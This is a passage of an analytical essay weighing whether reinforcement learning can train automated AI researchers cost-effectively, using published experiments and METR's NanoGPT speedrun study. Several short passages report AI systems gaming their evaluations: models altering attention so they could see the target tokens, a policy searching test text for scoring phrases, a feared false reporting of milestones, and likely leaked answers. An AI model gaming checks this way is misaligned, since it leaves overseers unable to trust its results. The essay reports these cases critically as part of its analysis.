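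In AI research, a quick match might be "lower the learning rate when the model is larger", which probably transfers well. Judging whether an unfamiliar architecture deserves a large test is closer to Patel's general habit. A laboratory could recover the full cost of training an AI researcher through better training settings alone, even if that researcher had little judgement about new ideas.

### What it costs to train on long tasks

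If skill doesn't transfer from short tasks, the laboratory has to train on long ones. In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates that training on a difficult software task costs $10 to $1,000, assuming 100 to 1,000 long episodes at $0.10 to $1 each. A reader replied on the Redwood Research page that this was too low by a factor of 10 or 100, because a company would probably want about 10,000 episodes, in 100 updates of 100 episodes each.

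At Greenblatt's prices, 10,000 episodes cost $1,000 to $10,000. But the two estimates may not be comparable, because he counts the episodes for one task, whereas 10,000 seems more like the total for a whole training run, which normally covers many tasks. Neither figure includes the experiments that an AI researcher would run. For 1,000 episodes, one $2.70 test per episode would add $2,700, which is affordable, while one full-size test per episode would add $13.5 billion.

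Another reader asked whether training for month-long work would need month-long episodes, and expected the cost to be astronomical. Time may be the tighter limit. The policy can't learn from a batch of episodes until they finish, and *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* notes that training on attempts from even a slightly outdated policy can be unstable. However many GPUs the laboratory owns, a hundred updates run one after another take about 42 hours with 25-minute experiments and more than eight years with month-long episodes.

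### When the skill goes out of date

The training must also save more trials than it used before changes in the field make it outdated. Suppose the researcher saves 900 trials per problem at first, but this saving halves with every 50 problems because new architectures make its experience less relevant. It would then save about 65,000 trials in total, fewer than the 100,000 used to train it. To recover all 100,000, the saving would have to take at least 77 problems to halve.

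Similarly, Greenblatt says companies can reuse training tasks in several training runs, but the tasks may eventually become obsolete. He also expects better methods of creating these tasks to carry over to much later models less well than other algorithmic improvements do. Retraining an existing automated researcher could be cheaper than starting again, but it would still add to the total cost.

Rewards can also steer a model away from good ideas that take a long time to verify. In *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science*, Dwarkesh Patel argues that testing a scientific theory can take decades or centuries. Copernicus's model of the planets predicted their positions less accurately than Ptolemy's older one. Astronomers had rejected the idea that the Earth moves because nearby stars did not appear to shift, and nobody measured that shift until 1838.

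The same research strategy can also succeed on one problem and fail on another. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers inferred an unseen planet and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also failed to match Newton's theory, they looked for another planet, but Einstein's theory of gravity explained the mismatch in 1915. Rewarding the inference of a new planet would have reinforced the correct explanation for Uranus but the wrong one for Mercury.

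Much of AI research is easier to check than astronomy, so Patel's argument applies better to changes of approach. For years, neural networks did worse than rival methods on many tasks, until researchers made them much larger. A policy trained on small tests at the time would have stopped proposing neural networks.

Patel concludes that a society of AI scientists would need members with different biases who pursue unpopular ideas for a long time. Training on a common reward seems to reduce that diversity. Zhang and colleagues found 15.6 different openings among 16 answers from their untrained model and only 3.2 after reinforcement learning. A laboratory could train several researchers on different rewards to keep their ideas diverse, but each would need its own trials, and those trials would help with fewer problems.

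## Experiments that used reinforcement learning to improve AI

Since at least 2016, years before language models could write working training code, researchers have used reinforcement learning to train models that design other AI systems. Their results give some evidence on premise 4, the claim that training a searcher only moves the trial and error into the outer loop. The most informative comparison is between a trained policy and a search that doesn't learn, because if the policy needs just as many trials, training it hasn't saved any.

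### Neural architecture search

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small network, the controller, to design larger ones. The controller wrote each design as a list of choices, each depending on the ones before it. In their main experiment, the networks it designed classified small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset, into ten classes. For each layer, the controller chose the height, width and number of filters (small grids of weights that the network slides across the image), with four options for each. It also chose which earlier layers to connect to that layer. Even without counting the choice of connections, there are about 10²⁷ possible 15-layer networks.

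Each design trained for 50 passes through 45,000 images. The reward was its accuracy on 5,000 other images, cubed to widen the gap between good designs. Accuracies of 90% and 95%, for example, became rewards of 0.73 and 0.86. The controller started with random weights, so everything it learned about architectures came from scored trials. Its first designs had six layers, and the limit rose by two after every 1,600 trials, so it learned to make short lists of choices before long ones.

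The search ran on 800 GPUs at once and tested 12,800 designs. After some further tuning, the best one misclassified 3.65% of the test images, 0.09 percentage points fewer than the best earlier network of a similar kind. One human design in the same comparison did better still, at 3.46%. A second search looked for a recurrent cell, the repeated unit in an older type of language network. It lowered the perplexity on a standard text dataset, Penn Treebank, to 62.4, which was 3.6 better than the previous record. (Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better.)

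Two surveys give different figures for the computation this took. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) gives two weeks on 800 GPUs (about 270,000 GPU-hours), and *AutoML* (2019) gives 28 days (about 540,000). If all of it went to the image search, each trial took 21 or 42 GPU-hours on the slower GPUs of the time.

Later methods needed far less computation. ENAS (efficient neural architecture search) trains one large network that contains every candidate design. Each candidate uses the weights from its part of that network, so the search can score it without training it separately. *AutoML* reports that ENAS found a design for CIFAR-10 in about ten hours on one GPU. The survey describes this as nearly 1,000 times faster than the original search, but its own figures imply that ENAS used over 50,000 times fewer GPU-hours.

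Sharing weights lowers *c*, the cost of a trial. Whether the controller also lowers *N*, the number of trials, is a separate matter, and early papers tested it poorly. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, point out that some gave random search only a few trials, while others made it train every design in full. They gave it early stopping instead. Random search then reached an error of 2.85% on CIFAR-10, compared with the published 2.89% for ENAS, and a perplexity of 56.4 on Penn Treebank, compared with 56.3. (Both methods chose from newer and better sets of building blocks than Zoph and Le had, so the figures say nothing about progress in searching.)

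When Li and Talwalkar also let random search share weights, it set a record for automated search on Penn Treebank. DARTS, which uses gradients instead of reinforcement learning, still beat random search with early stopping. None of the 12 recent papers Li and Talwalkar checked had released enough material to reproduce its search exactly.

*Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) offers an explanation for the near tie. The ENAS controller's internal state held no meaningful information about the architectures it produced, so it had little basis for choosing better ones. Sharing weights between architectures may also have distorted the scores it learned from. An excellent design will score badly if it has to share weights with a mediocre one that needs very different values.

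Random search does not always match efficient search methods. *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* (Bender, Liu et al., 2020) compared the two on a series of larger and harder search spaces for recognising and locating objects in images. The outcome depended on the problem, but the efficient methods did substantially better on some large, realistic tasks. This fits Real and colleagues' finding that good designs were so common in expert-designed search spaces that random search was at little disadvantage. On the early benchmarks, then, most of the saving came from reducing the computation needed for each trial, and little came from the learned controller.

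### A gradient through the learning process

A score measures how good a design was but doesn't show the policy how to change it. A team at Google DeepMind avoided this limitation while searching for a new reinforcement learning algorithm. People had worked out the existing algorithms by hand over many years. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) had already tried to find such rules automatically, when it was unclear whether a machine could find alternatives to the field's basic concepts. The successor, DiscoRL, appeared in *Nature* five years later, and *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works.

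DiscoRL searches for an update rule, which determines how an agent's weights change after it acts and receives a reward. A neural network called the meta-network replaces the hand-written equations normally used for this rule. Agents also make extra predictions whose meaning nobody specifies in advance, and the meta-network can use them in any way that helps learning. The meta-network starts with random weights, so the first update rule is random too. Many agents, each in its own environment, then learn with the shared rule, and their performance determines how the meta-network changes.

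Let *η* stand for the weights of the meta-network and *θ* for those of an agent. One learning step changes *θ* to *θ*′ = *θ* + *U*(*θ*, *η*), where *U* is the update rule. If *J* is the agent's performance after the step, the chain rule of calculus gives

∂*J*/∂*η* = (∂*J*/∂*θ*′) × (∂*θ*′/∂*η*).

The first factor is how performance depends on what the agent learned, and the program estimates this dependence from the agent's play. The second is how what the agent learned depends on the rule. Their product, the meta-gradient, shows whether to raise or lower each weight of the meta-network.

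A model with one weight shows why this provides more information than a score alone. Suppose the weight starts at 0, its ideal value is 3, and the error is the square of the difference between them. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of *a* moves the weight to 6*a*. At *a* = 0.1, the weight becomes 0.6 and the error 5.76. A searcher can't tell from that score whether the learning rate was too high or too low, and has to run a second trial with another rate. But the error after the step is (6*a* − 3)², and its slope at *a* = 0.1 is −28.8, so a slightly higher rate would have reduced the error.

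A search that uses only scores needs a million and one trials to estimate the slopes for a million settings by changing one setting at a time. Differentiating through the learning process gives all the slopes from one run, using a few times the computation of that run. With only one setting, this saves a single trial. The method greatly weakens the idea that a trial must yield only a few bits, but it is consistent with premise 1 because the rule still has to be tried on real agents.

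Oh and colleagues trained one rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and tested it unchanged on two other families of games. They trained a second rule, Disco103, on all three families, and tested both rules on three further games, including the dungeon game NetHack. The discovered rules matched or beat the leading human-designed algorithms on several demanding benchmarks. The rules also worked for agents with many more weights than those used in the search, and they improved as the team added more, and more varied, environments. The search ran hundreds of agents in parallel, and the team had to develop several techniques to make computing the meta-gradients practical.

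An automated AI researcher could use this method only for part of its work. A meta-gradient exists when a small change to the design causes a small, calculable change in the result. Adding a layer, replacing the tokenizer and rewriting a data filter have no meta-gradient. The search also proceeds by small improvements and covers only the rules that the meta-network, which people designed, can express.

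### Evolutionary search over executed ideas

Si and colleagues removed most restrictions on designs by letting language models propose any change to a training program that the models could describe in words. They separately applied reinforcement learning and evolutionary search with fixed model weights to the same two tasks. Evolutionary search produced the largest gains.

The post-training task started from a GRPO program for mathematics, and the score was the highest validation accuracy reached within a fixed time. The pre-training task used web text, and the aim was to reach a validation loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible on eight GPUs. During the search, the team used the loss after 25 minutes as a proxy for this time and timed only the winning design. In early tests, several proposals changed the attention mechanism so that the model could see the tokens it was supposed to predict.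 To prevent this, the team froze the evaluation settings and made the model predict one token at a time.

The evolutionary search used three models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5. Over ten rounds, each model generated 500 ideas for post-training and 800 for pre-training, and wrote the code for its own ideas.

| | Post-training (accuracy) | Pre-training (time to target) |
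|---|---|---|
| Existing program | 48.0% | 35.9 minutes |
| Best result of evolutionary search | 69.4% | 19.7 minutes |
| Best human result | 68.8% | 2.1 minutes |

At 3.3 GPU-hours per idea, 800 pre-training ideas take at most 2,700 GPU-hours, or about $5,300 at $2 an hour.

The best post-training result came from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its experiments showed that a plain policy gradient with the group's average reward as baseline worked better on this task than the full GRPO objective, and it then tuned the settings. The search reached its best score, 69.4%, early. Before the search, the best of 50 independent ideas from the same model had scored 60.4%, so more than half of the gain needed no feedback from earlier trials. The human score of 68.8% came from the best student in a Stanford course that set the same problem as an assignment. The 0.6-point lead is small, given that both results are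 the best of many attempts on the same validation problems.

In the pre-training task, people did far better than the search. The winning design, from Claude Opus 4.5, made training 1.8 times as fast by combining changes to the architecture, tuned settings and an average over saved copies of the network. As of December 2025, the record on the public leaderboard for this problem was 17 times as fast as the same starting program. The search had therefore doubled the speed 0.9 times, compared with 4.1 times for people.

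Using earlier results did help. With GPT-5 on the pre-training task, the evolutionary search clearly outperformed generating the same number of ideas independently from the second round on. But results from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 soon stopped improving, and only Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better designs in later rounds. Some ideas closely resembled those in research papers from the previous three months, which the models could not look up.

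### Reinforcement learning over executed ideas

Si and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the open model Qwen3-30B. They ran 40 rounds of 256 ideas on post-training and 68 rounds of 128 ideas on pre-training, or about 10,200 and 8,700 trials. By comparison, the evolutionary search used 500 and 800 trials per model. The pre-training run would have taken up to 29,000 GPU-hours, or about $58,000 at $2 an hour.

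The average reward rose in both settings. Average accuracy in post-training increased from 25.3% to 34.3%, and the average of one divided by the loss in pre-training increased from 0.194 to 0.246. However, the reward of the best idea in each round fluctuated without a clear upward trend. The best idea matters more than the average for research, because a laboratory can adopt one excellent design and ignore the failures.

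Fewer crashes could account for the whole rise in the average reward, because an idea that crashes earns zero. Leaving the pre-training program unchanged would earn 0.307, well above the final average of 0.246. If every idea that ran had exactly matched the existing program, the rise in the average from 0.194 to 0.246 would mean that the share of ideas that ran rose from 63% to 80%. The same calculation for post-training gives a rise from 53% to 71%.

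Two measurements support this interpretation. The model's reasoning before each idea became much shorter during training, whereas reasoning usually gets longer when models learn mathematics by reinforcement learning. In the first 20 rounds, code crashed more often for the ideas that followed the longest reasoning than for those that followed the shortest. Si and colleagues suspect that longer reasoning leads to more complicated ideas, which are harder to turn into working code, so the reward pushed the model towards short reasoning and simple changes.

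The range of ideas also narrowed sharply. In the first round of pre-training, 51 of the 128 proposals were versions of two ideas. One replaced the network's normalisation step, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a suitable range, with a similar standard one, and the other averaged saved copies of the network. By the last round, 119 of the 128 were versions of these two, so more than 90% of a batch that occupied 1,024 GPUs repeated ideas the model had already tested many times.

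### Why a higher average did not bring a better best

The reward makes this collapse almost inevitable. Suppose a safe idea always runs and reaches a loss of 3.25, for a reward of 0.308. An ambitious idea runs only half the time, but reaches 3.14 when it does, about the best loss that the evolutionary search found. Its average reward is 0.159. Reinforcement learning will therefore shift proposals from the ambitious idea to the safe one, even though the ambitious idea is the one worth finding. To match the safe idea's average reward, the ambitious idea would need a loss of about 1.6, far below anything a change to this program could achieve.

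In the evolutionary search, the riskier ideas produced the best result. When GPT-5 only adjusted existing settings for pre-training, the average loss was 3.254 and the best was 3.195. When it proposed new algorithms, the average was much worse, at 3.894, but the best was 3.170. An evolutionary search can benefit from this spread because it builds on the best ideas and loses only one trial when an idea fails. A policy that learns to raise its average reward moves away from new algorithms, even though they produced the best result.

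One remedy is to reward an idea only for the amount by which it beats the existing program, so that safe ideas earn almost nothing. But if only one idea in 1,000 beat the program, 88% of batches of 128 ideas would contain no success to learn from.

Si and colleagues tried three other remedies: showing the model some earlier results, rewarding longer reasoning, and penalising similar proposals. None brought a clear gain in the first few rounds, so they stopped these runs early. They suggest that the starting model may have had too little variety, that the reward gave it no reason to explore, and that some good ideas failed only because the coding model could not implement them. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against rewarding average scores with standard GRPO, but weaker evidence about reinforcement learning in general. The team also did not test whether any winning design would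 help a larger model.

### A small model trained for machine-learning engineering

Reinforcement learning did improve the best result in an experiment with narrower tasks. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion weights, on 12 problems from Kaggle, a data-science competition site. The model had to write a program that learned from the supplied data and made predictions, such as a leaf's species. The reward was the predictions' score. They trained a separate copy of the model for each problem until the reward stopped rising, which took one to three days on eight GPUs, or roughly 190 to 580 GPU-hours.

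By their count, the trained model beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 8 of the 12 problems, with an average improvement of 22%. Claude was a much larger model, but its weights stayed fixed while a program called AIDE managed its attempts and kept the best one. On the leaf problem, the small model's error fell to 0.124, compared with 0.436 for Claude and 0.884 for the untrained small model under AIDE. On a problem about matching phrases in patents, training raised the small model's score from 0.065 to 0.527, still far below Claude's 0.805. GPT-4o, another prompted model, improved little when it ran for 100 hours instead of 24.

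The comparison seems to favour the trained model. Its result was the best of 128 programs, and the grader that scored them also appears to have supplied the reward during training, so the model could fit its programs to the data used for the final score. The comparison also left out problems for which the small model could not produce a valid answer at the start.

The training in this work can favor fast programs over better ones, a problem for any attempt to train an AI researcher. Many training systems update the policy as soon as results arrive, to avoid leaving processors idle. Suppose the policy proposes two programs equally often, and one takes a second to run while the other takes 100. The system collects about 100 results from the fast program for each one from the slow program, so the fast one has about 100 times as much influence on the weights. Slow programs may also exceed the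 time limit. On a problem about requests for free pizza, the policy trained without a correction for running time converged on a simple statistical method that ran in under a second, although slower methods scored higher.

Yang and colleagues correct this by multiplying each update by the time the program took. If *π* is the probability of proposing a program and Δ*t* is its running time, the program produces about *πT*/Δ*t* results in a period *T*. Weighting each result by Δ*t* cancels the running time, so a program's influence depends only on how often the policy proposes it and how well it does. In practice, they also divide by the average time in the batch to keep the updates from becoming too large. The correction improved the best solutions by an average of 3.85%. It removes a bias against slow experiments but does not shorten them.

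Partial credit had a larger effect. A frozen copy of the small model added lines to each program that reported when the program had loaded the data, built a model, and so on, and the policy earned a small reward for each milestone. The best solutions improved by 22% on average. Without partial credit, some training runs never produced a valid answer. On one problem, the policy had learned to search the test text for phrases that would do well on the scoring formula, without training a model. Yang and colleagues did not train the frozen copy because a policy that wrote its own milestones would probably have learned to report progress it had not made.

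In half of the episodes, the policy also received an earlier program to improve. This helped on 10 of the 12 problems and raised results by 8% on average, so building on earlier work again made better use of the trials.

### A convergence proof without a useful rate

In *AutoResearch-RL*, Jain, Yadav and Kotian (2026) claim that an agent trained by reinforcement learning can improve a language model's training program indefinitely, and that it provably converges to the best achievable result. The agent edits the program, trains a model for five minutes on one GPU, and receives a reward based on how well the model predicts unseen text. It keeps edits that beat the best previous result and undoes the others.

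The proof assumes that every trial is an independent draw with at least some fixed probability *p* of improving on the best result so far. The agent discards failures, so its best result never gets worse, and with enough draws it approaches the optimum. Random search satisfies the same assumption whenever it can reach every design, so the proof doesn't show that learning helps. The assumption is also too weak to guarantee convergence to the optimum, because ever smaller improvements could stall above it.

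A further result in the paper concerns the rate. To come within a chosen distance of the optimum with a probability of at least 1 − *δ*, the agent needs about

log *δ* / log(1 − *p*)

trials, where *p* is now the chance that a single trial comes that close. For 95% certainty and a small *p*, this is about 3/*p*, the same as for blind search. If one edit in a million is good enough, the agent needs three million trials, which at twelve an hour take about 28 years. The proof is compatible with everything premise 3 asserts, because it puts no lower limit on *p* and doesn't show that training raises it.

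In the reported results, the trained agent lowered the measure of prediction error from 2.847 to 2.681 after one night and 101 trials, compared with 2.791 for random search and 2.734 for GPT-4o with fixed weights. But the trained agent started from a different model, Claude Sonnet 4, so its advantage over GPT-4o may not come from the training.

Longer runs brought diminishing returns. The error was 2.661 after 205 trials, 2.634 after 618 and 2.608 after 2,147. Each doubling of trials lowered the error by about 0.020 at first, then 0.017, then 0.014. If that pattern is real, the number of trials must grow somewhat faster than exponentially for the error to keep falling at a steady rate.

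Jain and colleagues measured 1.35 times as many experiments per hour when they stopped bad runs early. The paper attributes a 2.4-fold saving to early stopping, but that figure includes the benefit of an improved policy. The 1.35 figure is uncertain too, because their formula gives 1.5 for the values they report, while the agent completed only 9% more trials overnight than random search.

There are reasons to doubt the whole experiment. The paper lists "Claude AI" as an author affiliated with DeepMind, although Claude is Anthropic's model. It also describes adjusting Claude Sonnet 4, whose weights Anthropic has not released. One of its formulas rewards edits for resembling earlier ones, though its stated purpose is to encourage novelty. The paper's figures are therefore weak evidence for or against the objection until someone reproduces them.

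### Training the searcher during the search

Juneja, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery*, split the work between two models. A "scientist" model chooses which earlier experiment to build on and what to try next, and a coding model carries out the proposal. Most of their results come from a version called ARTS, which uses OpenAI's o3 as the scientist and keeps its weights fixed. Only the variant ARTS* uses reinforcement learning. Its scientist is Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, and GRPO updates a small set of added weights as experimental results come in.

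The reward differs from the one that Si and colleagues used in a way that may explain why the best results improved. A proposal earns 1 if its score is in the top 30% of all results so far and 0 if it beats the starting program without getting that far. It loses 0.2 if it does worse than the starting program and 0.5 if it produces no valid score. As the search finds better designs, the threshold rises, and a safe idea that once earned the full reward stops earning anything. In tests on three tasks, this reward led to an average score of 1.03, compared with 0.29 for the best alternative. (On this scale, 0 is the starting program and 1 the best human result.)

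The scientist also has to list several different proposals with a probability for each, and a separate program draws one at random. After training, the proposals still covered six to ten kinds of strategy per task. Variety increased during training on three of the four tasks where Juneja and colleagues measured it.

Across 12 tasks from the MLGym benchmark, training raised the small model's average from 0.72 to 1.01. The final average overstates how close the model came to human level, because a single task inflates it. The trained model predicted who survived the sinking of the *Titanic* with 99.8% accuracy, which counts as 3.6 on the scale, while the best human result was 83%. The passengers' fates are public, so leaked answers are a likelier explanation than skill. Without this task, the average rises from about 0.52 to 0.77, a large gain but well short of the best human results.

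Most of the remaining gain comes from four tasks. In one, an agent has to find its way through a maze while seeing only part of it, so it needs some form of memory. Other methods tried designs with memory but dropped them when the first versions trained badly. The trained scientist returned to the idea and refined it until the agent scored 53.0, just above the best human result of 52.5 and well above the 30.4 that the same model reached without training. On most of the other tasks, training made little difference.

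ARTS* matched or beat the o3 version on about half of the tasks, and its scientist model cost a fifth as much to run. That figure excludes the computation for the experiments, which is most of what premise 2 is about. The experiments need that computation whichever model proposes them.

### Premise 4 at small scale

Apart from DiscoRL, all these experiments trained a policy on the same problem it was meant to solve, so the trials used for training could not be spread over later problems. Premise 4 therefore holds for them almost by construction. Training could still be worthwhile if it found an equally good design in fewer trials than an untrained search, but the evidence for this is mixed. The ENAS controller did no better than random search on two standard benchmarks, though learned search did have an advantage in some of the larger search spaces that Bender and colleagues tested. Yang's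 and Juneja's small models did better with training than with prompting alone, but after thousands of trials, Qwen3-30B's best idea was no better than at the start.

Some of the designs did work on other tasks. The recurrent cell that Zoph and Le found for predicting words also set a record for predicting single characters, and DiscoRL's update rule worked in games that weren't used to discover it. But a good design can be reused even if it was found by blind search. To refute premise 4, the searcher has to use what it learned from finding one design to find the next in fewer trials.

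Testing whether reinforcement learning reduces the total number of trials requires training a policy on many research problems, freezing it, and comparing how many trials it and the untrained model need on new problems, with the training trials included in the policy's total. Guo and colleagues came close with their agent for choosing training settings, but they used a table of stored results and had to extrapolate to reach 30 tasks. In the pre-training run of Si and colleagues, the policy would have to save up to 29,000 GPU-hours on later problems to offset its training. By the end of the run, it was proposing the same two ideas 93% of the time.

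## What more trials have bought AI research agents

Most AI research agents search with fixed weights, so the main ways to improve their results are to use a better model or run more trials. Under premise 3, gains grow with the logarithm of the number of trials, so each doubling adds the same amount. If going from 50 trials to 100 gains one percentage point, going from 5,000 to 10,000 also gains only one.

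### Karpathy's autoresearch

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published one of the simplest such agents, autoresearch, in 2026. A language model edits the training program for a small language model, runs the program, keeps the edit if the validation loss falls, and otherwise undoes it. A progress chart from his repository, which Garry's List reproduces, shows that the agent kept 15 changes from 83 experiments. Most of the changes adjust settings. For example, the agent halved the batch size and raised the learning rate for particular layers.

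Karpathy also let the agent work for two days on nanochat, a small language model that he had already tuned carefully. Fortune (2026) reports that it ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that improved training. Together, the 20 changes cut the time a model with twice as many layers needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80, according to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026). This 11% reduction averages about 0.6% per change.

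The agent kept about one change in six in the shorter run and one in 35 in the longer one. The drop fits premise 3, but these were separate runs, and Karpathy's earlier tuning may have left less to find in the second. The result on the deeper model is more informative than either count, because changes that helped the small model only by chance would not have sped up the deeper one.

In a second round, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The time fell by another 8%, to 1.65 hours, and this time some of the gain came from changes to the architecture. The second round was nearly as productive as the first, but the agent was drawing on contestants' earlier discoveries.

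### Six strategies with 100 trials each

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam et al., 2026) compared autoresearch with five more elaborate agents on 18 machine-learning tasks, such as protecting the privacy of training data or making a language model forget a set of facts. Each task gives the agent a published method to improve. All six agents used the same model, GPT-5.4, and the same code editor, so they differed only in how they chose what to try next. Each agent attempted every task three times, with 100 trials per attempt, for a total of 32,400 trials. A trial took at most 40 minutes on one GPU.

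In the table, a gain of 1 would mean moving from the worst possible score to the best. (Three tasks have no worst possible score, and there a gain of 1 means going from the published method's score to a perfect one.)

| Agent | How it searches | Average gain | First improvement | Share of gain from trials 51–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | Branches out from the best designs and keeps a journal of results | 0.193 | Trial 16 | 30% |
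| Autoresearch | Keeps a change only if it helps | 0.192 | Trial 9 | 19% |
| AIDE | Improves the best program or repairs a broken one | 0.178 | Trial 11 | 12% |
| OpenEvolve | Evolves several populations of programs | 0.151 | Trial 15 | 22% |
| AIRA | Divides trials between promising and neglected branches | 0.132 | Trial 16 | 32% |
| The AI Scientist v1 | Lists ideas at the start and tests each separately | 0.132 | Trial 13 | 11% |

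The share of gains that came from the second 50 of 100 trials ranged from 11% to 32%. This roughly fits logarithmic growth, which predicts 15% for a search that starts to gain at the first trial and 30% for one that starts at the tenth. If gains grew in proportion to the number of trials, the share would be 50%. Autoresearch found its best design at trial 91 on average, so it was still making small improvements near the end. The AI Scientist v1 typically found its best design before the halfway point.

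However, some of these curves flattened because the agents had nearly solved the task. In one fairness task, the published method had a gap of 0.173 in how it treated two groups, so the most an agent could do was close that gap. The AI Scientist v2 and OpenEvolve did so in every run. On the forgetting task, The AI Scientist v1 achieved 97% of the possible gain. In these cases, more trials could add almost nothing, no matter how hard the designs were to find.

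A hundred trials are also too few to identify the shape of the curve of gain against number of trials. On average, autoresearch achieved 81% of its 100-trial gain in the first 50 trials. If the gain after 100 trials is set to 100, three quite different curves fit the points at 50 and 100 trials.

| Trials | Logarithm | Power law | Approach to a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
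| 200 | 119 | 123 | 106 |
| 1,600 | 176 | 232 | 106 |
| 10,000 | 226 | 406 | 106 |

Only the logarithmic curve matches premise 3. Under a power law, a large enough increase in trials still produces a sizeable improvement. Once scores reach a ceiling, more trials don't help, either because the task allows no better score or because the agent has run out of ideas. An experimenter would have to continue the search for many more doublings to tell the curves apart.

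Zou and colleagues found that the best strategy depends on how common improvements are. They divided the tasks into two groups of nine by how readily changes had raised the score. Where improvements were common, autoresearch did best, with an average gain of 0.349. Only 9% of that gain came from the second half of the search. Where improvements were rare, autoresearch gained 0.035. On these harder tasks, The AI Scientist v2 and AIRA got 39% of their gains from the second half. A search with several branches may escape dead ends that trap autoresearch.

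The team then built an agent that begins like autoresearch and switches to up to three separate branches after 50 trials with almost no progress. Its average gain was 0.208, 8% more than autoresearch achieved with the same number of trials. This is weak evidence for the new strategy because results varied widely between tasks and the team used measurements from the earlier runs to set up the new agent. At most, the strategy reduces the number of trials needed by a modest factor.

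### When one candidate in 13 beats the baseline

*ASI-Evolve* (2026) ran a longer search of 1,773 rounds, which produced 1,350 candidate network architectures. Of these, 105 beat the baseline, the best by 0.97 points. That is about one success in 13 candidates, compared with one in 10 million programs for the simplest task in AutoML-Zero. A language model that starts from published research doesn't need millions of trials to find a small gain.

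The success rate is much less informative about large gains. If candidate quality followed a bell curve, the baseline would be about 1.4 standard deviations above the average candidate, and the best of 1,350 would typically be about 3.3 above that average. Doubling the gain to 1.94 points would then take roughly ten million candidates. If the distribution instead had an exponential tail that fit the same figures, it would take about 450,000. A search that builds on its successes might need far fewer.

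Noise could also account for some of the 105, because about half of the candidates that were exactly as good as the baseline would score above it by chance. At the prices used earlier, 1,350 trials cost about $3,600 with a model of 100 million parameters and $18 billion with one of 100 billion, so a search of this length practically requires small models. A gain of less than one point in a small model might not appear in a full-size one.

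### What $10,000 buys on the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun allows a direct comparison with people, because contestants have published each improvement since May 2024. Its target is the same as in Si and colleagues' pre-training task. By April 2026, 82 records had reduced the time to reach it from about 45 minutes to under two.

METR (2026) estimated how much human labour this progress took. Two leading contestants reported spending about 140 hours on six records that together saved 9.8%. METR also asked a language model to estimate the effort behind every record, then corrected its estimates because they were too low compared with the contestants' own. The corrected estimate was about 16 hours of work, or $2,500 at $150 an hour, for each 1% improvement.

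That cost stayed roughly constant while training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half. This is the most direct evidence against premise 3 in any of these tests. If each doubling of speed took eight times as much effort as the last (*r* = 8), a 1% gain would have cost eight times as much at the end of that range as at the beginning. But the range covers only one doubling, and METR doubts that the cost would stay constant over a wider one. The cost had already risen from about $200 per 1% for the first 18 or so records, which were cheaper because contestants could import techniques other researchers had developed.

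The estimate measures hours of work rather than trials. It leaves out the research that contestants read but includes their failures, which took up most of their time. One contestant spent about 20 hours on ideas that did not work while working on a single record. Another said that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute".

METR then let six AI models work on the same problem, starting from record 78. Each had 32 GPUs and could spend up to $10,000 over five days on its own reasoning and its experiments. Claude Opus 4.8's best final program was about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5's was about 1% faster. At the estimated human rate, the same money would have bought a speedup of about 4%. The agents were better value than humans only up to about $3,300 of spending for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5.

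The crossover point depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work. If a 1% gain costs people $10,000, GPT-5.5 stays ahead until $9,400, and Opus 4.8 stays ahead beyond the end of the experiment.

METR describes the newer models' gains as roughly logarithmic in spending, into the thousands of dollars. Its crossover points for different human costs imply how much each agent had gained at several levels of spending. Opus 4.8 had gained about 0.1% after $120, 1.3% after $3,300 and 1.4% by the end. GPT-5.5 had gained about 0.2% after $160, 0.9% after $2,300 and hardly anything more by $9,400. If each doubling of spending had kept adding as much as before, both agents would have gained another 0.4 percentage points over the last of these intervals, but Opus 4.8 gained about 0.1 and GPT-5.5 almost nothing. The curves therefore flattened faster than a logarithm, which suggests a ceiling on what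 these agents could find.

METR explains this by comparing researchers to apple pickers. An agent that can reach only the low branches strips them quickly and then finds little more. A second agent doesn't help, because it reaches for the same apples. A taller human picker is slower at first but keeps finding fruit. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants of its program, but most combined the same few settings. backlist's *NanoGPT-Bench* reports a similar result from another test on this problem. Three coding agents, including autoresearch, mostly tuned settings and recovered 9.3% of the human progress.

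If the apple-picking account is right, the flattening comes more from the agents' limits than from a scarcity of good designs. People kept finding improvements to the same program at a steady rate, so there were plenty left to find.

Random variation in scores can also produce a curve that looks logarithmic. In the original records of the experiment, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR ran their programs again. The best of 100 equally good designs scores on average 2.5 standard deviations above its true quality, and the best of 1,000 scores 3.2 above. An agent's best score will therefore rise slowly as it runs more trials, even if it discovers nothing. METR ran every apparent improvement at least 40 more times before counting it.

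Even some of the confirmed gains were of little use. The contest's maintainer would accept changes responsible for about 60% of Opus 4.8's improvement and 50% of GPT-5.5's. For example, he rejected a rule that stopped training the first time the loss reached the target, but liked GPT-5.5's faster method of loading data.

The agents' searches were also wasteful. Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of most agents' spending, and METR thinks a better set-up would cost much less. Lower costs would bring gains sooner but wouldn't necessarily make the final gains larger.

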